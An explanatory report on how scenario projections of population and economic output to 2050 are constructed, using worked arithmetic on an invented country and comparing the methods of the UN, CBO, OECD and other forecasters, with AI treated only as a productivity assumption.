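# Scenario projections of AI adoption and demographic change to 2050: how they are built and how far they can be trusted

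## What a scenario projection is and the arithmetic behind it

A scenario projection calculates how a population or an economy will look at a later date if a stated set of assumptions holds. For a national economy in 2050, the assumptions cover births, deaths and migration, how many people work and for how long, and how fast productivity, or output per hour of work, grows. Artificial intelligence mainly affects the assumption about productivity. The result is usually a path for inflation-adjusted gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year.

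Finance ministries, central banks, international organisations, universities and investment banks all make such projections. *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy* (Liu and McKibbin, 2025) gathers 22 studies from publishers including the Australian Treasury, the Bank of France, the World Bank and Goldman Sachs. Nine of them have projections that end in 2050.

The clearest use of projections is in planning pensions. A government that promises a pension to a 25-year-old today is committing money for the late 2060s, and it needs to estimate that spending as a share of the economy. *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), from the UK's independent fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility, projects that state pension spending will rise from 5% of GDP to around 9% by 2075-76 if policy stays as it is. Public debt projections rely on the same kind of calculation. Councils and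 ministries also start from population projections when they plan buildings and services, and the National Records of Scotland's *Uses and Limitations of Population Projections* lists schools, housing, land use and health care among their uses.

Migration policy also relies on these projections. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects that the US population will grow from 343.5 million to 371.5 million over those 30 years. Net immigration accounts for more than all of the growth, because deaths begin to exceed births in the mid-2030s. On these assumptions, if Congress ended net immigration, the population would be smaller in 2056 than it is today.

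### Projection, forecast, scenario, baseline

Take one sentence: "GDP in 2050 will be 27% higher than in 2026."

As a projection, the sentence means that if the working-age population shrinks by 0.5% a year, the same share of people keep working the same hours, and output per hour grows by 1.5% a year, then GDP in 2050 will be 27% higher. The author need not believe any of these assumptions, and the projection is wrong only if the arithmetic is wrong. If the sentence is instead a forecast, it states what the author expects to happen, and comparing it with actual GDP in 2050 will show how far off it was.

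Vanella, Deschermeier and Wilke (2020), in *An Overview of Population Projections*, make the same distinction between projections and forecasts. They add that every forecast contains a projection, since the forecaster must also calculate from assumptions, but a projection becomes a forecast only when its author vouches for the assumptions.

A scenario is a set of assumptions together with the projection that follows from them. The 2022 *Glossary* of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, requires a "coherent and internally consistent set of assumptions" and adds that a scenario is neither a prediction nor a forecast. How consistent the assumptions are depends on the author. When the Office for Budget Responsibility raises productivity growth in one of its scenarios, it also raises wages, and with them public-sector pay, pensions and benefits. It leaves interest rates unchanged, although faster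 growth could well move them.

A baseline is the scenario against which the author compares the others. If the 27% is a baseline, it is the reference point for estimating how much a faster spread of AI would add or a fall in immigration would subtract. A baseline is often not the most likely outcome, though people tend to assume it is. Liu and McKibbin describe the baselines in their survey as deliberately conservative about technological breakthroughs and political upheaval. They think such shocks will probably occur before the projections end, but leave them out because nobody can say what form they will take.

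Fiscal baselines also follow the law as it stands on a particular day. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projects that federal debt will reach 175% of GDP in 2056. The Committee for Responsible Federal Budget notes in *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook* that CBO finished its data before the Supreme Court ruled a set of tariffs illegal. Auerbach and Gale (2026) put US debt in 2055 at about 172% of GDP under current law, up from the 156% projected a year earlier, and trace much of the difference to changes in policy.

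The Office for Budget Responsibility publishes projections that it is nearly certain will not come true. In almost all its scenarios, UK public debt eventually grows without limit, and it expects some future government to act before that happens. The projections are useful for estimating how large that action would need to be. In the baseline, a permanent budget improvement of 3.8% of GDP from 2031-32 would bring debt in 2075-76 to about its present level of 95% of GDP. Judging such a projection by how well it matches actual debt in the 2070s would miss its purpose.

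Readers still treat projections as forecasts. Vanella and colleagues quote the demographer Nathan Keyfitz, who remarked half a century ago that the demographer produces a projection, "and his reader uses it as a forecast." The British investment platform AJ Bell ran a news story on the debt scenarios under the headline *UK debt will grow "explosively" if not addressed by governments*. The headline is conditional, but the story described the "official forecaster" as predicting pressure on spending, a few lines before it passed on the watchdog's warning that the scenarios were not forecasts.

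The terms are not used consistently. *Forecasts and projections*, guidance from the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, defines a projection as an extension of past trends and a forecast as one that also includes planned policy changes. By that definition, the 50-year debt figures would be forecasts because they include planned rises in the state pension age, although the people who produced them reject that term. The if-then meaning is more useful for 2050 because it directs attention to the assumptions.

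### Four numbers that multiply to GDP

A reader can take apart nearly any projection of GDP, whatever model produced it, with one line of arithmetic:

**GDP = people of working age × share employed × hours per worker × output per hour**

GDP equals people × (workers ÷ people) × (hours ÷ workers) × (GDP ÷ hours) by definition, because everything on the right cancels except GDP. This identity can't predict GDP on its own, but anyone who disputes a figure for GDP in 2050 has to identify at least one of the four numbers as wrong. The four numbers may also depend on one another. For instance, AI that raises output per hour might lower the share employed.

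Many people work past 65, so a projection that counts only 15- to 64-year-olds as working age will either leave out older workers' output or overstate the share employed. The Office for Budget Responsibility counts everyone aged 16 and over, and projects that about 61% of them will be in work for the next 30 years. That share stays flat because the ageing of the population lowers it while the share of 65- to 69-year-olds in the labour market rises, from under 30% in 2025 to nearly 45% by the mid-2040s.

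The size of a country's working-age population depends on past births, deaths and migration. The standard measure of births is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if she had them at a given year's birth rate for each age. In rich countries, a generation replaces itself without migration at a rate of about 2.1. *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (Bloom, Kuhn and Prettner, 2025) reports a world rate of 5 in 1950 and 2.24 now. It also reports projections of world population in 2050 that range from 8.9 billion, with an assumed rate of 1.61, to more than 10 billion, with an assumed rate of 2.59. The workforce in 2050 differs much less between these projections, because children born after 2034 will still be under 16.

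Output per hour can rise because workers have more equipment and software, which economists call capital deepening. It can also rise because the economy produces more with the same labour and equipment, which they call growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Economists measure TFP as the output that the amounts of labour and capital leave unexplained, so it includes new technology, better management and any errors in measuring labour and capital. In the British baseline, output per hour eventually grows by 1.5% a year, with 1.0 percentage points from TFP and the rest from capital deepening. AI can raise output per hour in both ways, since data centres count as capital.

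An invented country shows the identity at work. The dollars are those of 2026, so inflation plays no part.

| | 2026 | Change per year | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of working age | 10 million | −0.5% | 8.87 million |
| Share employed | 75% | none | 75% |
| Hours per worker per year | 1,700 | none | 1,700 |
| Output per hour | $60 | +1.5% | $85.77 |
| **GDP** | **$765 billion** | **+0.99%** | **$970 billion** |

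GDP in 2050 is 27% higher than in 2026, as stated earlier. The yearly growth rates of the four factors very nearly add up to the growth rate of GDP: −0.5% and +1.5% make 1.0%, and the exact figure is 0.99%. So a quick way to project GDP growth is to add workforce growth to growth in output per worker or per hour.

The Office for Budget Responsibility splits growth in this way. Its 2024 edition projected that UK GDP would grow by an average of 1.8% a year in the long run, and its 2026 edition projected 1.5%. The difference between the two rates is 0.3 percentage points, but the relative fall is one sixth. Confusing the two measures is an easy way to misread a table. Most of the fall came from expected workforce growth, which dropped from 0.3% a year to roughly zero after official statisticians lowered their assumptions on migration and births and cut their projection of the mid-2070s population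 by about 10 million. Expected growth in output per hour fell only from 1.5% to 1.4%. Projected GDP per person in the mid-2070s was therefore very similar in both editions, although the economy as a whole was smaller in the second.

### What 24 years of compounding does

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a total that earlier growth has enlarged. If GDP in 2026 is 100 and it grows at a rate *g* every year, GDP in 2050 is 100 × (1 + *g*)²⁴. That is about 127 at 1% a year and about 161 at 2%. A difference of one percentage point, which is small in any single year, leaves one economy 27% larger than the other by 2050.

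If output per hour in the invented country grows by 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%, and nothing else changes, GDP in 2050 is about $1,227 billion instead of $970 billion. The difference equals a third of the country's GDP in 2026.

Projections of economic growth often differ widely, depending on which past period they use as a guide. UK output per hour grew by about 2½% a year from 1975 to 2007 and has grown by about ½% a year since the financial crisis. Over 24 years, output per hour that starts at 100 would reach 181 at the earlier rate and 113 at the later one. Estimates of AI's effect differ by less. The Office for Budget Responsibility cites optimistic estimates that AI will add up to 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and cautious estimates of less than 0.2 points. If GDP starts at 100 and would otherwise grow by 1% a year, and the gain lasts all 24 years, GDP in 2050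 would be up to about 153 under the optimistic estimates and 133 or less under the cautious ones.

The gap widens over longer horizons. If TFP grows 1.3% a year instead of 1.0%, the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility projects that GDP in 2075-76 will be almost 17% above its baseline. If TFP grows 0.2% a year, the average since 2009, it projects that GDP will be about 35% below the baseline.

### Why scenarios take the place of confidence intervals

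Short-run forecasters usually put a confidence interval around their central number, a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability. Over longer periods, compounding widens this range. Suppose an economist expects GDP to grow 1.5% a year but thinks the average rate might be a percentage point higher or lower. If GDP starts at 100, the range is 100.5 to 102.5 after one year and 113 to 181 by 2050, which is too wide to help a pensions minister much.

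Liu and McKibbin also argue that the intervals widen until they stop being informative. Their deeper argument is that past behaviour is a fair guide to how wrong a forecast may be over a few quarters, but over decades the uncertainty lies in the driving forces themselves, in technology, politics and institutions. Nobody has a good way to measure that uncertainty, so the width of the interval is also a guess. They conclude that long-run work should set out several plausible futures, state the assumptions behind each in full, and be judged more by the quality of the decisions people make with it than by the accuracy of its numbers. The conclusion about scenarios is sound, but the test of success is hard to apply because nobody observes the decision a government would have made with a different projection. A poor projection could therefore go undetected for a long time under this test.

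Vanella and colleagues criticize scenarios because a handful of paths covers little of what could happen, any one exact path is very unlikely, and the author generally attaches no probability to any of them. They prefer to treat births, deaths and migration as random quantities and report the spread of outcomes. The case for this approach is strong for births and deaths, which change slowly and have long statistical records, but much weaker for AI's effect on output per hour, where the record is only a few years long.

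The Office for Budget Responsibility compromises by taking the high and low TFP rates in its scenarios from recent UK history, the decades before the financial crisis and the years after it. It gives no probabilities, but growth at these rates has happened before. However, neither scenario can go outside the range of the recent past. The high scenario adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to productivity growth, half of what the most optimistic estimate of AI's effect in the same document would add, though the baseline already includes some gain from AI.

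## How population is projected to 2050 and how accurate this has been

The invented country in the previous section loses 0.5% of its working-age people a year, so their number falls from 10 million in 2026 to 8.87 million in 2050. Statisticians know more in advance about this number than about the other three that are multiplied to give GDP, because almost everyone who will be of working age in 2050 is already alive. Projecting it mostly means following those people as they age.

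### One year of the cohort-component method

National statistical offices, the UN and most academic demographers project population with the cohort-component method. They start from a count of people by age and sex, and move each cohort (everyone born in the same year) forward one year at a time. Bachler, Mersmann and Ritchie (2026) built a public version for the website Our World in Data, described in *Population projection tool*, that splits each year into four steps. Some people in each cohort die, the survivors become a year older, people arrive from abroad or leave, and newborns enter at age zero. To count the newborns, demographers multiply the number of women at each age by the birth rate for that age and add up the results. The population at the end of these steps is the starting population for the next year.

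The example below shows one such year for the invented country, with working age defined as 20 to 64. Real projections have separate figures for men and women at each year of age, but three age groups are enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Under 20 | 20 to 64 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | 3,200,000 | 10,000,000 | 3,800,000 | 17,000,000 |
| Births | +150,000 | | | +150,000 |
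| Deaths | −1,000 | −22,000 | −150,000 | −173,000 |
| People turning 20 | −165,000 | +165,000 | | 0 |
| People turning 65 | | −210,000 | +210,000 | 0 |
| Net migration | +3,000 | +17,000 | 0 | +20,000 |
| **Start of 2027** | **3,187,000** | **9,950,000** | **3,860,000** | **16,997,000** |

The figure for births is a quick estimate from the total fertility rate, which adds up the birth rates for each age. If a country has about 100,000 women at every age from the mid-teens to the late forties, a rate of 1.5 gives about 100,000 × 1.5 = 150,000 births a year.

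The working-age group shrinks by 50,000, the 0.5% assumed earlier. Deaths and migration nearly cancel out. Most of the loss, 45,000, arises because 210,000 people turn 65 while only 165,000 turn 20, and both groups were born decades ago. Repeating the calculation 23 more times with similar rates gives about 8.9 million people of working age at the start of 2050, 4.6 million aged 65 and over, and a total population of about 16.2 million.

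Demographers rarely dispute this arithmetic. Bachler and colleagues applied a simplified version of it to the UN's own assumptions for 237 countries and territories. Their results for 2100 differed from the UN's projected populations by a median of 2.4%, and almost 80% were within 5%. The largest differences were in very small territories and in places such as Qatar, where the result depends on exactly who migrates. This test checks only the arithmetic, not whether the UN's assumptions about births, deaths and migration are sound.

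### How the UN projects births

Most projections of national economies to 2050 take their population figures from a national statistical office or from the UN. The latest UN edition is the Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024). New editions usually appear every two years, but the Division still listed the 2024 one as current in October 2026. The US Census Bureau published newer projections for 21 countries, including Japan, Indonesia, Turkey and the United States, on 5 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Population Estimates and Projections Through 2100* (2026).

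The UN's demographers divide the history of birth rates into three phases. Before the transition to low fertility, birth rates are high. The demographers don't model this phase, because every country has now left it. During the transition, fertility falls, usually fastest soon after the fall begins and more slowly as it nears replacement level. After the transition, fertility fluctuates around a low level.

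For a country in transition, they model each year's fall in fertility as a function of its current level, fitting a curve for each country. They estimate all the curves together in a Bayesian hierarchical model, so the curve for a country with a long record of falling fertility depends mainly on its own history, while the curve for one whose decline has just begun depends mainly on what happened elsewhere. They then add random disturbances and simulate 2,000 possible future paths for each country. The average of these paths is the medium scenario, and their spread gives the ranges that should contain the outcome with 80% and 95% probability.

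After the transition, a simpler rule applies:

**next year's rate = μ + ρ × (this year's rate − μ) + a random shock**

Here μ (mu) is the country's long-run fertility level, and ρ (rho) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how slowly fertility returns to it. Suppose, for illustration, that fertility is 1.2, μ is 1.6 and ρ is 0.95. Without shocks, fertility is 1.22 a year later and 1.48 after 24 years. The equation builds in a recovery whenever μ is above the present rate, so the projection depends heavily on how μ is set.

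The UN estimates where low fertility ends up using countries where it has already recovered. It puts a country in the post-transition, or recovery, phase once its five-year average fertility has dropped below 2 children per woman and then risen twice in a row. By 2023, 39 countries had met this test. Their average long-run level is 1.62 children per woman in 2100, with a 95% range of 1.33 to 1.85. Countries where fertility fell and never rose, such as South Korea, contribute nothing to this estimate, yet all their simulated paths eventually enter the recovery phase.

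That is a selection problem, and it pushes the projected long-run fertility level upwards. The UN's demographers acknowledge that recovery is not universal, and they partly allow for the problem by keeping fertility low for the near future in countries with no sign of a rise. But a past rise doesn't guarantee that fertility will stay up. The United States is one of the 39, and the Congressional Budget Office's *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) puts its fertility at 2.12 in 2007 and 1.60 in 2024.

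The UN produces its best-known alternatives, the high and low variants, without this model, by adding a fixed amount to each country's medium fertility rate or subtracting it: 0.25 children per woman in 2024–28, 0.4 in 2029–33 and 0.5 from 2034 onwards. Mortality and migration assumptions stay as in the medium scenario. The adjustment is the same whether a country's medium rate is 1 or 4, and the UN attaches no probability to the result. For the world as a whole, the variants are more extreme than they look, because they put every country above its medium path, or every country below it, for the rest of the century. In the 2,000 simulated paths, by contrast, high fertility in some countries partly offsets low fertility in others.

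The simulated ranges leave out errors in the starting population, and these errors can be large for countries without a reliable census.

### IIASA, IHME and the Congressional Budget Office

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, projects population by education as well as age and sex. Women with more schooling have fewer children in most countries and tend to live longer, so IIASA's demographers project how many girls will finish school and use that to help estimate births and deaths. They base future rates on the judgement of a large panel of experts and publish a set of scenarios that climate researchers also use. In the recent update of their middle scenario, world population peaks at about 10.1 billion around 2080.

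The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, goes further in tying births to causes. Its researchers count how many children each cohort of women has had by the age of 50 and relate that number to women's schooling and to whether women who want contraception can get it. The cohort figure is not distorted when women postpone having children, whereas the total fertility rate for a single year drops even if they go on to have as many as their mothers did. However, cohorts still in their twenties have no final number yet. In IHME's 2020 projection, schooling and contraception keep spreading, fertility keeps falling, and world population peaks at 9.7 billion in 2064, about two decades before the UN's peak of 10.3 billion.

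The CBO uses the simplest method, extending past trends in the birth rates of women at each age. It expects women to keep delaying births, so its projected rate for women under 30 falls from 0.74 children per woman in 2026 to 0.60 in 2056, while the rate for women 30 and older rises from 0.85 to 0.93. The total fertility rate stays at about 1.53 from 2036. The CBO projects birth rates separately for women born in the United States and women born abroad. Until recently it used the UN's fertility projections to help set the rates for foreign-born women, and dropping them lowered its projected total.

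The trustees of Social Security, the US public pension system, project that fertility will rise to 1.90 births per woman by 2045 and stay there, 0.37 above the CBO's figure. That difference is about three-quarters of the gap between the UN's medium and high scenarios. Both the trustees and the CBO expect women to have more of their children after 30, but they disagree about how far these later births will make up for those lost at younger ages.

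### Why births hardly reach the workforce by 2050

The example of the invented country shows why a gap of that size hardly matters for projections of the economy to 2050.

This example treats the births of 2026 as known, starts the UN's variants in 2027 and assumes 100,000 women at each childbearing age. An extra 0.25 children per woman then means 25,000 more births a year from 2027 to 2031. An extra 0.4 means 40,000 more a year from 2032 to 2036, and an extra 0.5 means 50,000 more a year after that.

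Only people born before 2030 will be at least 20 at the start of 2050. Just three years of extra births fall before that cutoff, adding 75,000 people, or 0.8% of a working-age population of 8.87 million. The effect on output would be smaller than 0.8%, because all 75,000 would be between 20 and 22 and many would still be studying.

The total population includes all the extra children born from 2027 to 2049, who number 125,000, then 200,000, then 650,000, or 975,000 altogether. This falls to about 900,000 because the cohorts now turning 20 are smaller than those now in their thirties, which leaves the country with about a tenth fewer potential mothers by the late 2030s, even after migration. The high variant therefore adds about 5.5% to a total of 16.2 million, and the low variant removes about the same.

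If the variants started in 2024, as they do in the UN's published tables, the figures would be about 2% for the working-age group and 6% for the total. The births of 2024 to 2026 have already happened, so variants for them are no longer necessary.

GDP in 2050 is nearly the same in the high variant as in the medium scenario, but GDP per person is about 4% lower because the high variant has more people, most of the additional ones children. The comparison ends just before these children start work, so it doesn't establish whether more births make a country poorer in the longer term.

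After 2050 the gap opens quickly. If the working-age group in the medium scenario keeps shrinking by 0.5% a year, the extra births of the high variant do the following:

| Start of | Extra people aged 20 to 64 | Share of the working-age group |
|---|---|---|
| 2050 | 75,000 | 0.8% |
| 2060 | 440,000 | 5% |
| 2070 | 890,000 | 11% |

By the 2050s the extra children are also having children, which these figures leave out until 2070. Small differences in fertility compound across generations. With a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is about 95% as large as its parents' at a fertility rate of 2.0, 71% as large at 1.5 and less than half as large at 1.0. *Long-term population projections* (2024) extends the calculation past 2100 and finds that each decade of delay before fertility starts to rise towards replacement leaves the world population permanently smaller. Errors in projected births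 therefore matter much less in a projection that ends in 2050 than in one for pensions in 2075.

World population has a similar inertia, but toward growth. The UN Population Division attributes 79% of the projected growth through 2054, about 1.4 billion people, to the present age structure. Past growth has produced so many young women that births will exceed deaths for decades even if each woman has only about two children.

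### Migration and retirement move the workforce sooner

Migrants are mostly young adults, so they join the workforce as soon as they arrive. In the invented country, net migration is 20,000 people a year, of whom 17,000 are of working age. Doubling net migration from 2027 would add about 390,000 working-age people by 2050, or 4.4%, roughly five times as many as an increase of half a child per woman would add. Ending net migration would subtract the same number. A doubling would not be extreme, since it would bring yearly net migration to 0.24% of the population, compared with the CBO's long-run assumption of about 0.33% for the United States.

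Death rates matter less at these ages. If 10% fewer people aged 20 to 64 died each year, the country would have about 50,000 (0.6%) more people in that age group by 2050.

Migration is also the hardest of the three inputs to project, because governments can change it within months. In January 2025 the CBO projected a US population of 372 million in 2055. A year later it projected 364 million, with growth stopping in 2056. About two-thirds of that cut came in a September 2025 update that took account of new immigration policy. The CBO lowered its figure for net immigration from 2.0 million to 410,000 for 2025, and from 1.6 million to 570,000 for 2026. Lower immigration accounts for most of the difference in projected population up to 2035, and lower fertility for most of it afterwards.

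So the 30-year projection changed by 2.1% after one year's news, more than twice the effect of the fertility variants on the invented country's workforce over 23 years. The CBO assumes that net immigration will climb back to about 1.2 million a year, close to its average from 1990 to 2021. It follows the laws and policies in force on 30 September 2025 and has no evidence that future governments will allow this much immigration. The Penn Wharton projection starts with about 5 million fewer people than the CBO's and ends in 2056 with about 7 million more, so the two projections of growth over 30 years differ by about 12 million.

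The 2024 edition was the first to apply a probabilistic model to migration in every country. Where the model's long-run result differed too much from what the UN's demographers expected given a country's history, they set a target by hand and shifted all 2,000 simulated paths to match. For the Gulf states, they capped the number of migrants. These adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that the spread of the simulated paths partly reflects what the demographers already believed.

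The age at which people stop working matters, as migration does, because it affects adults who are already alive. The invented country will have about a million people aged 65 to 69 in 2050. If their share in the labour force rose by 15 percentage points, about as much as the Office for Budget Responsibility expects in Britain, and everyone who joined found work, the country would have 150,000 more workers. This would add a little over 2% to the 6.65 million workers it would otherwise have, more than twice the high variant's effect. A government can achieve part of this increase by raising the pension age, whereas a policy on births that starts after 2030 would add no one aged 20 or over by 2050.

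### How well earlier projections did

Projections of the world's total population have been fairly accurate. In 1958 the UN projected a population of 6.28 billion in 2000. The actual number was between 6.1 and 6.2 billion, so the projection was less than 4% too high after more than 40 years. Migration between countries doesn't affect the world total, and an overestimate for one country often offsets an underestimate for another.

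*Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report by a panel of the US National Research Council, compared past projections for individual countries by the UN and other agencies with later estimates. The average error in total population, whether too high or too low, was 4.8% after five years and 17% after 30. Interpolating between these figures gives an error of roughly 14% over 24 years. Errors were larger for small countries and for poor ones, often because the starting count was wrong. The error for a rich country with good records should therefore be smaller than 14%, though the projection would still be far from exact.

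Errors also differ by age, and forecasts have been most accurate for people of working age. Nico Keilman, a demographer at the University of Oslo, compared official forecasts in industrialised countries with what happened and found that they had predicted too many small children and too few very old people. They came closest for the ages in between, as the arithmetic above suggests, because few people die between 20 and 64 and nobody born after the forecast reaches 20 for two decades. The errors matter more for pension planners, whose costs depend on the very old. In a 2008 article on 14 European countries, Keilman also found that official forecasts had not become more accurate over 25 years. Computing power and data had improved a great deal in that time, but births, deaths and migration had not become any easier to predict.

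Projections overestimated the number of children because demographers kept expecting low fertility to recover. In the mid-1990s the UN still assumed that countries with low fertility would return to replacement level. It then lowered the long-run level to 1.85 children per woman, which it used for all countries up to its 2010 edition. The present model uses a separate level for each country, with the average of 1.62 mentioned above. The US Social Security trustees still assume a rise to 1.90.

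Some recovery in fertility is plausible. Women in many countries have been having children later, which lowers the yearly fertility rate while the average age of mothers is rising. The rate should rise once that age stops rising, as happened in several European countries around the turn of the century. Demographers still disagree about how much of the fall is due to this delay and how much to women ending up with fewer children.

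In *Terra Incognita*, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026) argue that nothing in an economy pushes fertility back to 2.1, and they expect only a small rebound when people stop postponing births. They guess that long-run fertility will be near 1 in East Asia, around 1.2 in Latin America and perhaps 1.5 in northern Europe, compared with the UN's average of 1.62 for the countries it counts as recovered. They fit a statistical model to 236 countries since 1950 and find that 219 of the country-specific trends are falling, with none levelling off. They conjecture that this is because modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness easier. They also mention that AI could change birth rates, a possibility that belongs with the feedbacks between ageing and the economy.

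Their claim about the present is easier to check. They put world fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 children per woman, against 2.23 in the UN's medium scenario. The world's replacement level is about 2.2, not 2.1, because child mortality is higher in poor countries. On their estimate, humanity has probably dropped below replacement for the first time. A news summary of the study, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, reports their caution that the gap is a few hundredths of a child, within the error of the statistics, though it matters little whether the crossing falls in 2025 or 2027.

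Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports from the same paper that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected, a shortfall of 9.3%. The figure covers only countries with fresh data and may not hold elsewhere, but a 9.3% error within a few years of publication is large for a rate that usually changes slowly. If present trends continue, the two economists expect world population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056, close to the UN's low variant, which peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053. The economists therefore treat as their central case a path similar to one the UN publishes to illustrate unusually low fertility.

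The UN has been moving in the same direction more slowly. In 2014 its model implied a probability of about 30% that world population would peak before 2100. By 2024 the probability was 80%. United Nations (2024) also projected 700 million (6%) fewer people in 2100 than the UN had projected ten years earlier. Probabilities should change with new data, and one change is weak evidence, but a rise this large in a decade, on a question about the rest of the century, suggests that the earlier range was too narrow or too high. The likely reason is the assumption about recovery, because the simulated paths can vary only as much as the history they are based on.

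However, the errors have not all been in the same direction. When *Beyond Six Billion* came out, the UN's medium projection for 2050 was 8.9 billion, and the panel gave a 95% range of 7.9 to 10.9 billion. The UN's medium projection is now about 9.7 billion, well inside that range. It rose partly because birth rates in much of Africa fell more slowly than expected, even as the UN became more pessimistic about low-fertility countries.

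If births in the invented country were 9.3% below the medium scenario every year from 2027, in line with the recent shortfall, the total population in 2050 would be about 300,000 (1.8%) smaller and the working-age population about 40,000 (0.5%) smaller.

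## How the economy apart from AI is projected

Demographers can count most of the workers of 2050 today, but nobody can count how much those workers will produce. Economists instead build output up from the things that make workers productive. Most long-run projections do this with an equation called a production function:

**Y = A × K^α × (H × L)^(1−α)**

Y is GDP, and L is labour, in workers or hours. H is human capital, a measure of the average worker's schooling and skill. K is the stock of buildings, machines and software, and A is TFP. The exponent α (alpha) determines how strongly output responds to capital. Economists usually base it on capital owners' share of national income, which is about a third.

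With α at one third, 10% more labour and 10% more capital together raise output by 10%, but doubling capital alone raises it by only about a quarter, because the same workers have to operate twice the equipment. Growth that relies on investment alone therefore slows down.

For small changes, GDP growth is TFP growth plus a third of capital growth plus two thirds of the growth in labour and human capital. The invented country's 1% a year could be made up like this:

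| | Growth per year | Weight | Points of GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours worked (L) | −0.5% | 2/3 | −0.33 |
| Human capital (H) | +0.2% | 2/3 | +0.13 |
| Capital (K) | +1.0% | 1/3 | +0.33 |
| TFP (A) | +0.87% | 1 | +0.87 |
| **GDP (Y)** | | | **+1.00** |

*Demographic Change and Long-Term Economic Growth Path in Asia* (Lee and Song, 2023) applies the same calculation to real countries from 2010 to 2019. China's GDP grew by 7.7% a year, of which capital contributed 4.6 points, TFP 2.4, human capital 0.6 and labour only 0.1. Japan's GDP grew by 1.2% a year. TFP contributed 1.4 points, while a shrinking workforce reduced growth.

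### Where the inputs come from

For labour, most modellers multiply the projected population by assumed employment rates. In *OECD global long-run economic scenarios* (Guillemette, 2025), the OECD does this by birth cohort. If women born in one decade work more than women born in the decade before, the model carries that lead forward as they age. A short trend can therefore have a large effect on the projection. Women's employment in India has risen in recent years, according to official data, and extending that rise adds 0.7 percentage points a year to India's projected growth per head up to 2050. In the EU, more work by women and older people will make up for only part of the fall in the working-age population, according to the European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026).

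Projecting a country's capital stock requires a rule for investment, and these rules vary considerably across the 22 global studies that Liu and McKibbin survey. PwC, the consulting firm, assumes that each country's investment share of GDP moves towards the international average, so very high rates in emerging Asia fall and very low ones in Africa rise. CEPII, a French research institute, derives investment from saving, and saving partly from the age of the population. The OECD assumes that every country's capital stock moves towards 3.4 times yearly output, the past average of advanced economies.

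The invented country would have about $2.6 trillion of capital in 2026 under the OECD rule. If 4% of it wears out each year and GDP grows by 1%, the country must invest 3.4 × 5% = 17% of GDP to keep the ratio of capital to GDP steady. If it invested more and raised the ratio by a tenth, GDP would end up about 5% higher and then grow at its old rate. Economists call this one-time rise in output, spread over some years, a level effect, to distinguish it from a growth effect, which is a lasting rise in the yearly growth rate.

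Projections usually estimate human capital from years of schooling. PwC extends each country's schooling trend from the past two decades and multiplies it by an assumed return to schooling. If an extra year of schooling makes a worker 10% more productive and the average rises by half a year by 2050, human capital grows by about 5%, which is the 0.2% a year in the table.

TFP is the hardest input to project. Modellers separately project how fast it will grow in the leading economy, usually the United States, and how fast other economies will catch up.

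The rates of technical progress assumed for the leader are not directly comparable, because some modellers apply technical progress to labour alone and call it labour efficiency, while others apply it to labour and capital together, as TFP. Over the long run capital grows with output, so labour efficiency growth of 1% a year raises output per worker by 1% a year, while TFP growth of 1% a year raises it by about 1.5% a year. The last two columns below make that conversion.

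| Projection | What grows | Assumed rate | Output per worker, long run | Output per worker in 2050 (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2025 | Labour efficiency | 1.0% | 1.0% | 127 |
| IIASA, 2017 | TFP | 0.7% | 1.0% | 128 |
| Liu and McKibbin, 2025 | Labour efficiency | 1.4% | 1.4% | 140 |
| Australian Treasury, 2013 | Output per worker | 1.7% | 1.7% | 150 |
| PwC, 2017 | TFP | 1.5% | 2.2% | 170 |

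The OECD and IIASA make nearly the same assumption under different names. PwC's 1.5% figure is odd, because its projection for US GDP per head grows by only 1.33% a year, and ageing explains little of the difference. Either capital lags far behind output in PwC's model, or the 1.5% is closer to labour efficiency than to TFP. Using the figure as TFP in another model could overstate output in 2050 by about a fifth.

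The OECD's 1% is roughly the average for large advanced economies over the past 30 years. Until 2019 the OECD used 1.5%, and the cut lowers projected output per worker in 2050 by 11%. Those 30 years include the spread of the personal computer and the internet, so a scenario that adds gains from AI to the 1% assumes that AI will do more than new technology usually does. Liu and McKibbin cite the economist Charles Jones, who suggests that US GDP per head may have grown by a steady 2% a year for 150 years because a major new technology arrived every few decades. On that view, part of AI's contribution would only maintain the old trend.

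### Catching up with the leader

All the surveyed models assume some convergence in technology, so countries further behind can grow faster by copying existing technology. In the OECD's version, a country closes a fixed percentage of its remaining gap with the United States each year. The percentage depends on the rule of law, openness to trade and investment, and stable inflation. A country with average scores closes about 1.3% of the gap a year, and the range is zero to 2.6%.

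The table below applies those speeds to three starting points for 24 years. It measures the gap in logarithms, as the OECD does, and leaves out all other factors.

| Labour efficiency in 2026, US = 100 | 2050, no catch-up | 2050, 1.3% a year | 2050, 2.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 93 | 95 |
| 50 | 50 | 60 | 69 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | 29 |

For the country already near the top, the choice of speed changes output by 5%. For the poorest it nearly triples it.

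Modellers also have to decide how to treat countries growing faster or slower than their gap with the leader implies. Goldman Sachs adds a momentum term to TFP growth, based on how a country's GDP per head has grown relative to the leader's over the past decade. The OECD also uses one, which halves about every six years. At that rate, a country now growing one percentage point a year more slowly than the catch-up equation predicts would have about 8% less output in 2050 than predicted. If the shortfall never faded, output would be 21% lower.

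The fading matters because most OECD countries with a momentum term have a negative one, so as it fades, the model projects that their disappointing productivity will recover. Guillemette states openly that the method treats the causes of the slowdown as persistent but not permanent. The UN similarly projects a recovery for low-fertility countries that have shown none.

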